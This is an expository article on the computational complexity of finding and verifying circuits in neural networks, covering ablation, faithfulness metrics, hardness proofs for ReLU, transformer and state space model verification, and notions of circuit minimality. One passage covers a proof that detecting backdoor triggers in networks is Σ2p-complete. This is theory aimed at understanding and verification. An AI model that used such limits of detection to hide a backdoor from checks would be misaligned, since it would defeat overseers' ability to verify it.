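# The computational complexity of finding circuits in neural networks and checking explanations of them

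## Circuits, claims about them, and how hardness is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Its explanations often take the form of a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that, according to whoever proposes it, produces some behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by hand, with search algorithms, or both. Finding a circuit takes computation, and so does checking that a proposed circuit does what its proposer claims. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires, provides theorems about both tasks. Many of the theorems about finding circuits are discouraging. Those about checking are more mixed, because the difficulty depends heavily on exactly what is claimed about the circuit.

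### Networks as graphs

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple function to each result. In theoretical work that function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number a layer outputs is the *activation* of one *neuron*. The network is a graph with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges. A *forward pass* is one run of the network on one input, and it is the natural unit for measuring how much computation a check takes.

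Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to run in one's head. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

The output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which always equals the larger of the two inputs. On the input (5, 3) the hidden neurons hold 2, 3 and 0, and the output is 5. On (5, −3) they hold 8, 0 and 3, and the output is again 5.

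Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can be described in the same way, but with larger nodes. These are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) lists feature channels in image networks, attention heads, connections between heads, and single neurons as possible components. Many researchers now specify a circuit by its edges, since two circuits can have the same nodes but different connections between them.

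The most studied example is a circuit in the language model GPT-2 for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the correct next word is "Mary". *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 963 edges in the published circuit for this task, but only 24 in the one for completing Python docstrings in another small model.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

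To test whether a subset of components produces a behaviour, researchers run the network while overwriting the activations of all components outside the subset. Overwriting activations to delete their contribution is called *ablation*. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) survey the options in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Zero ablation replaces activations with zeros, and mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over some set of inputs. *Patching* replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input, and is called *resampling* when that input is drawn at random.

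These choices matter even in Bollig's tiny network, where they can change a circuit's output on a single input. Suppose the proposed circuit contains h₁ and h₂ but not h₃. On the input (5, 3), zero ablation of h₃ gives the correct output, 5. Mean ablation over the inputs (5, 3) and (5, −3) replaces h₃ with its average, 1.5, and gives 3.5. Patching in the value of h₃ on (5, −3), which is 3, gives 2.

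Researchers who study language models mostly prefer the mean or a resampled value to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value for a component and can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use. Means and resampled values keep information that is constant across the chosen inputs, such as the fact that the text is in English, and remove only what varies, which helps isolate one task.

A circuit is *faithful* if its output matches the full network's within a stated tolerance, on a stated set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the condition as

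‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where f_G(z) is the output of the full network on input z, f_C(z) is the output of the circuit with fixed values everywhere outside it, and δ is the tolerance. With δ = 2, the proposed circuit {h₁, h₂} passes on (5, 3) under zero and mean ablation and fails under patching. A circuit that passes when everything outside it is ablated is a *sufficient circuit*. Theorists often set δ to zero and require the same output exactly.

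Studies of language models usually compare two probability distributions over the next word. Geng and colleagues, for example, average the gap between the distributions over 100 prompts, with three donor prompts for each. This requires 300 ablated runs per candidate circuit, in addition to the runs of the intact model and the donors. *MechRL* (2026) rescales such a gap so that a perfect match scores 1 and a network with every edge cut scores 0.

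These scores can be unreliable. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure, and that small changes in procedure could greatly change a circuit's score. Geng and colleagues tested whether the score correctly ranks two circuits of equal size. They compared pairs of edited circuits on a task where GPT-2 must complete a range of years with a later year. The circuit with the better score did worse on unseen prompts in 4.4% of pairs when the score used resampling and in 53.4% when it used zero ablation. They always measured performance on unseen prompts with resampling, which biases the comparison against zero ablation. Among circuits returned by discovery algorithms, the error rate under resampling was between 13.2% and 24.4%, depending on the algorithm.

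A circuit can match a model's outputs without working the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls agreement in input-output behaviour a crude surrogate for agreement in the underlying algorithm. A checkable claim therefore has to name the circuit, the ablation, the tolerance and the inputs. Confirming it shows only that the circuit passes that test, which may not capture the mechanism.

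### Prover and verifier

The *prover* finds an explanation and argues for it, and the *verifier* decides whether to accept it using limited computation. The prover might be a research team, a search algorithm with no guarantees, or another AI model. A *certificate* is data that lets the verifier confirm the claim without repeating the search.

Checking a circuit may take less computation than finding one. A network with 30 hidden neurons has 2³⁰ subsets of them, a little over a billion. If someone claims that one subset reproduces the network's output on a given input, a verifier can check this with two forward passes, one of the full network and one with the other neurons ablated. The verifier does not need to trust the person making the claim or know how they found the subset. Whether checking remains easier than finding depends on the form of the claim.

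### Four forms of claim

Take a network with 20 inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, and 30 hidden neurons.

A claim about **one input** is a *local* claim, and it costs the two passes just described.

A claim about every input is a *global* claim. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so the direct check runs both the network and the ablated network 1,048,576 times. A laptop does that quickly for a network this small, but each extra input variable doubles the number of inputs, which exceeds 10⁹⁰ at 300 variables. Refuting a global claim can take very little computation, since a single input on which the outputs differ is enough. In Bollig's network, {h₁, h₂} with h₃ set to zero is right whenever x₂ is zero or positive and wrong on (5, −3), where it gives 8. Confirming that no such input exists is the hard part. When inputs are real numbers, as in the regions that Hadad and colleagues consider,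 listing them all is impossible even in principle, and a verification tool has to analyze the whole region at once.

Claims about **an average** fall in between. Checking exactly whether "the circuit agrees with the network on 99% of inputs" takes all 1,048,576 runs. A random sample can estimate the figure, and the number of runs needed depends on the desired precision and hardly at all on the number of inputs. However, a sample can easily miss rare failures. If the circuit and the network disagree on exactly one of the 1,048,576 inputs, the claim that they agree on every input is false, but their average agreement is nearly 100%, and a random sample of 1,000 inputs misses the disagreement about 99.9% of the time.

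The last form is that a circuit is **the smallest** that works. This is a statement about all the circuits nobody has proposed. If the prover offers ten hidden neurons and says that no smaller set suffices on a given input, there are 22,964,087 smaller sets to rule out. If "suffices" means on every input, each of those sets must fail somewhere, and the naive check could take up to 24 trillion passes. (Weaker senses of "minimal" exist, some of them far cheaper to check.)

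### Polynomial time, NP and coNP

Complexity theory deals with *decision problems*, which are yes-or-no questions with infinitely many instances. "Does this circuit match this network on this input?" is one, and each instance is a particular circuit, network and input written out as data. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the length of that data. P is the class of decision problems that have such an algorithm. *Computational Complexity Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that theorists treat problems as feasible if the number of steps grows polynomially and infeasible if it grows exponentially. For data of length 60, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 3,600, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than 10¹⁸. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so checking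 whether a circuit matches a network on one input is in P. Checking the match on every possible input by running through them all takes exponential time.

**NP** is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula, is there a way to set its variables to true or false that makes the whole formula true? For the formula

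(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

the assignment "a and c true, b false" is a certificate, and anyone can check it by reading the formula once. Finding an assignment is another matter. A formula with 20 variables has 1,048,576 of them, and nobody knows an algorithm that handles every formula in polynomial time.

**coNP** is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. It includes checking whether a formula is true under every assignment, since one falsifying assignment proves that the answer is "no". It also includes checking whether a circuit matches a network on every binary input.

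Theorists compare the difficulty of problems by *reduction*, a polynomial-time translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the second problem then gives a fast algorithm for the first. SAT reduces to the problem of deciding whether some binary input makes a network output 1, because ReLU neurons can compute logical operations. If x and y are 0 or 1, then ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y"; "or" can be built from these two. Any formula therefore translates into a network of about the same size that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. A fast algorithm for the network problem would thus solve SAT quickly too.

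A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete, and so is the network question above, where an input that produces a 1 serves as the certificate. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain feed-forward networks, and treats single neurons as the components. It proves that deciding whether at most u neurons suffice to reproduce the output on a given input is NP-complete. It also proves that deciding whether the output on a given input survives the ablation of every set of at most k neurons from a given group is coNP-complete.

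### Beyond NP

Some questions about networks appear to be harder still. The table gives one for each of the remaining classes.

| Class | Kind of question | Example about a network |
|---|---|---|
| #P | How many solutions are there? | How many circuits reproduce this network's output on this input? |
| PP | Do more than half of the candidates work? | Do more than half of all binary inputs make this network output 1? |
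| Σ2p | Is there a choice that works for every case? | Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that matches this network on every binary input? |
| PSPACE | Can an algorithm with polynomial memory, and any amount of time, find the answer? | If two players take turns to set the input bits, can the first player force the network to output 1? |
| W[1]-hard | Does the problem stay intractable when a chosen parameter is small? | In a network with few layers, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the output on this input? |

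PP and #P matter for claims about averages because computing an exact average over binary inputs amounts to counting. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a machine with instant answers to PP questions could in polynomial time solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, the family of alternating questions that includes Σ2p.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that the global search for a small circuit is Σ2p-complete. This problem appears to be harder than NP because a proposed circuit is harder to check. In the local problem, two forward passes are enough to check one, but in the global problem the verifier must decide whether the circuit works on every input, which is a coNP question.

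W[1]-hardness is strong evidence that a problem is not *fixed-parameter tractable* for a chosen parameter k, such as the number of layers or the size of the circuit. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where f can grow arbitrarily fast and c is a constant that does not depend on k. Such a problem can be manageable even if it is NP-hard, as long as k stays small in practice. For example, finding a circuit of 5 neurons in a network of 10,000 by trying every set of five means checking about 8 × 10¹⁷ candidates, whereas an algorithm with running time 2ᵏ·n² would need about 3 billion steps.

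P lies inside both NP and coNP, these two lie inside both Σ2p and PP, and all of them lie inside PSPACE. Nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE, so every claim that a circuit problem is intractable depends on an unproven conjecture. Adolfi and colleagues rely on two that most theorists accept, that P differs from NP and that the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems differs from W[1].

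All of these theorems also concern the *worst case*. An algorithm's running time at size n is defined as the longest it takes on any instance of that size. Given the conjectures, a hardness theorem therefore rules out a fast algorithm that is right about every network, but not one that is right about most of them. The hard instances in the proofs are networks built by hand, with weights that encode a logical formula or a graph puzzle. Adolfi and colleagues say they did not explore the structure of learned weights, and the theorems alone do not establish whether trained networks are ever this hard.

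## Proving a property of a network for every input

Testing inputs one at a time cannot confirm a global claim about a circuit when the inputs are real numbers. The same is true of a guarantee about a network, such as that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" while another plane is close and approaching. Research on *neural network verification* studies such guarantees, and its theorems also apply to circuits because a claim about a circuit is easy to rewrite as a claim about a network.

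### The verification problem

An instance of the verification problem consists of a ReLU network with rational weights, an input region, and a set of forbidden outputs. Linear inequalities, such as 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 or y₁ ≥ y₂, define both the region and the forbidden set. The answer is "yes" if some input in the region produces a forbidden output. Such an input is a *violation*, and the network is safe for that region and forbidden set if no violation exists. Many papers call the problem *reachability*, since the question is whether the network can reach the forbidden set from the region.

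Many claims can be rewritten in this form. Suppose an image classifier with ten labels should keep its label for an image when each pixel changes by at most 0.01. The region contains all the slightly changed images, and the forbidden outputs are those where another label scores at least as high as the original. The claim splits into nine instances, one for each other label. Bollig also lists fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision) and the equivalence of two networks. Both compare two runs, which a single larger network can carry out side by side.

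A claim about a circuit can be checked the same way, using a network that runs the full network and the ablated one on the same input and outputs the difference. If the ablation sets h₃ to zero in Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers, the difference is h₃, which equals ReLU(−x₂). The claim that the difference stays below 3 for x₁ from 0 to 5 and x₂ from −3 to 3 is false, because the input (5, −3) gives a difference of 3. If x₂ starts at −2 instead, the claim is true, as the formula shows. Larger networks usually have no such simple formula.

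### Translating a formula into a network

Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The hardness proof reduces 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or", to verification. The reduction is similar to the one for binary inputs, with an input that violates the property in place of one that produces a 1, but real-valued inputs need an extra step.

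Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause (a or b or c) becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

The expression equals 1 if at least one variable is 1, because the number inside the ReLU is then zero or negative, and it equals 0 if all three variables are 0. For a negated variable, 1 − a takes the place of a. With m clauses, the sum of their expressions is m exactly when every clause is true.

Take the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c). Its clauses become

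- y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- y₂ = 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

and the formula is true when y₁ + y₂ = 2.

This works as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number, and linear inequalities can only restrict an input to a whole interval. The reduction therefore adds two neurons for each variable x and requires that

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) = ½.

The left side is the distance between x and ½, so the equation holds only for x = 0 and x = 1. The forbidden set consists of the outputs where this distance is ½ for every variable and the clause total is m.

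| Input (a, b, c) | y₁ | y₂ | Total | Distances from ½ | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½, ½, ½ | yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½, ½ | no |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½, ½ | no |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | no |

The last row shows why the extra neurons matter. An even simpler case is the contradiction "a and not a", written as (a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a). No assignment makes it true, but the input a = ½ gives a clause total of 2, so without the extra neurons the network would violate the property.

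Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published the first proof along these lines in *Reluplex*, but got this step wrong. They used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and wrote that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But it holds for every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are zero, so the translation of "a and not a" has a violation when it should have none. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found the error and supplied the version with ½. Katz and colleagues repaired the step differently in an extended version of their paper.

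Sälzer and Lange also showed that verification is already hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. For n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m hidden neurons. It adds up the inputs' distances from ½ and, for each clause, subtracts ReLU(1 − a − b − c) or its counterpart with negations. With all inputs between 0 and 1, the output reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The two-clause formula above needs eight hidden neurons, and the output is 3/2 at (1, 0, 0), ½ at (1, 1, 0) and 0 at (½, ½, ½). In the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed that the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are.

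### Why a violation has a short certificate

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input as the certificate. The verifier runs the network on it and checks the output. But a certificate must have polynomial length, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Katz and colleagues gave no reason why there should be a violating input with a short description whenever the property fails.

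Sälzer and Lange filled this gap with a different certificate, a list that records whether each ReLU neuron is active (passes its input through) or inactive (outputs zero). With these choices fixed, every neuron computes a linear function, so finding a violation means solving a system of linear inequalities (a linear program), which takes polynomial time. By a standard theorem, a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution also has one with polynomially many digits. So the violating input does work as a certificate, provided the prover picks one that is short enough.

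By the same argument, networks with few ReLU neurons are easy to verify. A network with k ReLU neurons has at most 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and a verifier can solve one linear program for each. With 20 ReLU neurons, that is about a million linear programs. If k is bounded by a constant, the problem is in P, however many inputs the network has.

### Why safety may have no short proof

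As with any global claim, one input can refute the claim that a network is safe, but confirming the claim is harder. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so deciding that none exists is coNP-complete.

If a network is safe, a proof of its safety always exists, but it may be very long. For every pattern of active and inactive neurons, the prover can show that the corresponding linear program has no solution by giving multipliers that combine its inequalities into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. The proof for each pattern is short, but the number of patterns can be enormous. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLU neurons each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

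If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, whatever proof system is used. This follows from a 1979 result by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow about proofs of *tautologies*, formulas that are true under every assignment. They defined a proof system as any method whose proofs a computer can check in polynomial time, provided that every tautology has a proof and no other formula does. They proved that a system in which every tautology has a proof of polynomial length exists if and only if NP = coNP. The reduction above extends this result to networks. A formula is a tautology when its negation has no satisfying assignment, so the reduction turns every tautology into a true claim that some network is safe. If all true safety claims had short proofs, all tautologies would too.

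The theorem allows many networks to have short proofs. It does not establish which networks lack them, or whether anyone would ever train such a network. Katz and colleagues used their own verification tool to prove several properties of the 300-neuron aircraft networks, including that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other plane is far enough away. Their search could ignore many of the ReLU neurons, which greatly reduced the number of cases. The theorem also applies only to proofs that a verifier reads, not to exchanges in which the verifier can question the prover.

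### How the cost grows with input dimension and depth

The reduction from 3-SAT uses one input per variable, so its hard instances have many inputs. It doesn't rule out that networks with few inputs are easy to verify. This matters in practice because researchers often assume that high-dimensional data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the property can be checked in polynomial time. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane, and the 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions. The network is linear inside each region, so the property can be checked there by solving one linear program per forbidden inequality. With three inputs there are up to 166,751 regions, and with ten inputs up to about 19 trillion. Each further hidden layer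 can cut every region again in the same way. For d inputs, ℓ layers (ℓ − 1 of them hidden) and n neurons per hidden layer, the method takes time n^((ℓ−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* holds. This conjecture, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, then for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n in any algorithm's running time must grow in proportion to d, so a better algorithm could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor. With one hidden layer the problem is W[1]-hard for the parameter d, and each further hidden layer moves it up one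 level in the hierarchy of classes that starts with W[1].

The proof needs a reduction that keeps the number of inputs small. The reduction starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours, where the task is to find k vertices, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. The network has k inputs, one per colour, however many vertices the graph has, and the value of each input stands for the vertex chosen for that colour. The vertices are numbered from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which all sums of two entries are different, so the sum of two inputs identifies the pair of vertices. If the task has a solution, the largest output of the network is k + k(k − 1)/2, the number of vertices and edges in the solution. Otherwise, the largest output is at least 1 lower.

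Depth has a similar effect. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even when its input is a single real number, if the network has enough layers.

Even estimating the largest output of a network to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Such an estimate still distinguishes a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is often all that a reduction needs. Some related questions are much easier. For a network with one hidden layer and d input neurons, an algorithm can decide whether any two different inputs share an output in time (d + 1)ᵈ multiplied by a polynomial. The width of the network doesn't affect the factor (d + 1)ᵈ, so the algorithm can handle a wide network with four input neurons.

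### Backdoors and uncertain weights

The verification problem involves one search, for an input, but other properties combine two searches. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies such properties by writing each as a logical sentence about the network and looking at its quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every". Sontag proved in 1985 that for sentences built from linear inequalities, the number of alternations between the two phrases determines the complexity class. A ReLU network can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", with only a few for each neuron, so Sontag's theorem applies directly.

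If a property uses only one kind of quantifier, checking it is in NP or coNP. Wurm shows that checking several security properties is coNP-complete, including monotonicity (raising an input never lowers the output) and non-interference (the output does not depend on a private part of the input).

A network has a *backdoor* if some trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, makes it give the attacker's chosen label on every input that contains the trigger. Wurm proves that deciding whether such a trigger exists is Σ2p-complete when the trigger's values come from a finite list. The problem combines "there is" and "for every" in the same way as the search for a small circuit that matches a network on every binary input. So no method can always detect backdoors by making polynomially many calls to an ordinary robustness checker, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which theorists consider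 very unlikely. The proof needs the finite list because, in the networks Wurm builds, an attacker who may choose any real number can pick ½ and so make a variable and its negation both false, which no assignment to a formula can do.

The complexity also changes when the weights are uncertain. Bit-flip attacks, radiation and imprecise analog chips can all alter the weights of a deployed network. The problem is then to decide whether some input and some combination of weights within given limits lead to a forbidden output. For example, a chain of two neurons without ReLUs, each of which multiplies its input by a weight, outputs w₂·w₁·x. This is linear in x when the weights are known, but when they are unknown it is a product of three unknowns, and linear programming no longer applies.

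Wurm proves that this version is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class lies between NP and PSPACE. Its complete problems are probably not in NP, because a solution can be hard to write down exactly. The equation w² = 2, for instance, has only irrational solutions, so listing digits does not give an exact certificate. The result holds even for networks without ReLU neurons, which are easy to verify when the weights are known, and even when each weight may vary only within a very narrow interval. It concerns the worst combination of weights and does not cover random noise on them.

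### Transformers, state space models and long inputs

A feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs, and if a violation exists, one can be written with polynomially many digits. Language models can, in theory, take text of any length, and how hard they are to verify depends largely on how long the shortest violation can be.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) treats a transformer as a device that accepts or rejects a text. Each attention head in its model copies information from a single position, the one with the highest score. The paper studies *emptiness* (does the transformer reject every text?) and *equivalence* (do two transformers accept the same texts?). Equivalence is close to the global claim about a circuit in a language model, because a transformer whose ablated heads output constants is still a transformer. Both problems are EXPSPACE-complete,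 meaning they are as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory, even if every number in the transformer has a fixed number of bits. This is a stronger result than NP-hardness because EXPSPACE is proven to be larger than NP, so the problems' difficulty doesn't depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

One of their examples shows why the problem is difficult. A small transformer-like program accepts only texts made of sixteen numbered blocks. Each block contains a four-digit binary number, a letter and a separator. The numbers run from 0000 to 1111, and neighbouring letters must form an allowed pair. The shortest accepted text has 96 symbols. With 20-digit numbers, the program is only moderately larger, but the shortest accepted text has about 23 million symbols.

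In the hardness proof, such texts record a computer's memory step by step, and the transformer checks that each step follows from the one before. If N is the number of binary digits, the computer has about 2ᴺ memory cells and can run for a number of steps that is doubly exponential in N. The shortest accepted text can be equally long. Even for N = 10, 2 to the power 2ᴺ has 309 digits, so a violation that is easy to describe in principle can still be too long to write down.

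Verification can be even harder for *state space models*, which process a text one token at a time and carry forward a list of numbers that they update at each step by a linear rule. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether such a model accepts at least one text. If the model's numbers can have unlimited precision, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every model. The proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it halts. Alsmann and Lange build a state space model that reads a text as the record of a run, keeps the two counters among the numbers it carries forward, and accepts only if every step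 is legal and the run halts. The model therefore accepts some text exactly when the machine halts.

Restrictions make the problem decidable. The table gives results for models whose update rule multiplies each carried number by a factor that may depend on the current token.

| Restriction | Does the model accept any text? |
|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length | undecidable |
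| Constant number of bits per number | PSPACE-complete |
| Text no longer than n tokens, with n counted towards the size of the instance | NP-complete |
| Text no longer than n tokens, with n given as a binary numeral | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates and checking time may be exponential. With a constant number of bits, the model can be in only finitely many states. It never visits the same state twice while reading the shortest accepted text, because cutting out the part between the two visits would leave a shorter accepted text. The length of that text is therefore at most exponential in the size of the model. A transformer with equally limited numbers can look back at the whole text, which lets it force the shortest accepted text to be much longer.

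Deployed models have a maximum context length, which puts the transformer problem back in NP. The certificate is a text of at most n tokens that makes the model produce a forbidden output, and the verifier checks it with one forward pass. The problem is still NP-hard, because a transformer can evaluate a formula much as a ReLU network does. The construction uses two tokens for each variable, one for "a is true" and one for "a is false". For each variable, one attention head attends to a matching token and copies its value, 1 or 0, to the last position, where ReLU neurons compute the clauses as before. Tokens are discrete, so no extra neurons are needed to exclude ½. Alsmann and Lange note that Sälzer and colleagues obtained results similar to theirs for transformer encoders.

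This argument works only if the limit is comparable to the size of the model. A 20-digit binary number can specify a limit of a million tokens, so a text of that length is exponentially longer than the number itself. This is why the last two rows of the table differ. Even with a short context, being in NP does not make the search for a violation easy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of length 100, and proving that none of them is a violation is a coNP problem, as it was for ReLU networks.

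These worst-case results do not always predict how a tool performs. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, 2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language used to model what transformers can compute. Its programs can count how many earlier positions in a text satisfy a condition. One four-line program recognizes balanced brackets by counting opening and closing brackets and checking that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Whether a C-RASP program recognizes a trivial language is undecidable. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless translated such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has strong verification tools, and checked properties such as whether two programs accept the same texts. Synthesis and verification together took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark. The programs were small, and they had a readable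 structure from the start, which trained transformers lack.

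## Checking that a given circuit is sufficient and minimal

A verifier who is given a circuit has to check that it is sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the network's output when everything outside it is ablated. The verifier may also want to check that the circuit contains nothing superfluous, since the whole network is always a sufficient circuit for itself but explains nothing. "Nothing superfluous" can mean several things, and some of them take far more computation to check than others.

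### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality. Each applies to a circuit that is already faithful under some fixed test, with the inputs, the ablation and the tolerance chosen in advance. To remove a component from a circuit is to move it outside, where the test ablates it. A faithful circuit is

- *quasi-minimal* if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful
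- *locally minimal* if the removal of any single component makes it unfaithful
- *subset-minimal* if none of its proper subsets is faithful
- *smallest* if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components. Hadad and colleagues call this "cardinally minimal".

If the empty circuit is unfaithful, each kind of minimality implies the ones listed before it. Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimality as a weaker goal that a search can reach in polynomial time.

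Hadad and colleagues illustrate the four kinds with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the network computes x₂. A circuit outputs the XOR of the nodes it contains, and it is faithful if its output equals x₂ on all four inputs.

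| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆} | yes | no | no | no |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {v₂, v₄} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {v₁} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The full network is only quasi-minimal because removing v₆ does not change the output. In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing any one node changes the output, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is faithful alone. The circuit {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, which neither node computes alone, but it is twice as large as {v₁}.

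The circuit {v₁, …, v₅}, which Hadad and colleagues use as their example of one that is only quasi-minimal, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes changes the output. It is not subset-minimal, because some groups of nodes, such as v₂ and v₃, can be removed together without changing the output.

Of the 64 subsets of this network, 16 are faithful. All 16 are quasi-minimal, 8 are locally minimal, 5 are subset-minimal and 1 is smallest. Quasi-minimality means that some component matters, which is useful for breaking the behaviour but not much help in judging whether the circuit is concise.

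A locally minimal circuit can also be much larger than the smallest circuit. Another example from Hadad and colleagues is a network that outputs x for x between 0 and 1. It adds together the contributions of one node that holds x and m pairs of nodes, p and q, where each p contributes ReLU(x) and each q subtracts it. Setting any one of the 2m + 1 nodes to zero makes the output wrong, so the whole network is locally minimal. But the node that holds x is sufficient by itself, and m can be arbitrarily large.

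### What each check costs

On a single input, all the tests can share one pass of the full network, so each test adds only one ablated pass. The table gives the number of passes for a circuit of k components and for a circuit of 10 components in a network of 30.

| Claim | Passes on one input | 10 of 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 2 | 2 |
| Quasi-minimal, with the critical component named | 3 | 3 |
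| Locally minimal | k + 2 | 12 |
| Subset-minimal, by trying every subset | up to 2ᵏ + 1 | 1,025 |
| Smallest, by trying every smaller set | up to 2 + the number of smaller sets | 22,964,089 |

A verifier could check whether the 24-edge docstring circuit is locally minimal on one prompt with 26 passes, while trying every subset of its edges could take 16,777,217 passes. For the 963-edge circuit in GPT-2, the number of subsets has 290 digits.

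A cleverer method might avoid trying every subset, but no method is fast on all networks unless P = NP. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show this. Suppose the input is 1, each of five hidden neurons outputs 1, and the output neuron adds them with weights 9, 4, −6, 2 and 5, giving 14. Under zero ablation, removing a group of hidden neurons preserves the output exactly when their weights sum to zero. No single weight is zero and no two weights sum to zero, so checking every neuron and every pair would find nothing to remove. But 4 − 6 + 2 = 0, so the three neurons with those weights can be removed together.

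For networks of this form, checking subset-minimality means deciding whether any non-empty group of integers from a list sums to zero, a version of the NP-complete subset-sum problem. A smaller faithful subset is a short certificate that a circuit is not subset-minimal, so checking subset-minimality on one input is coNP-complete.

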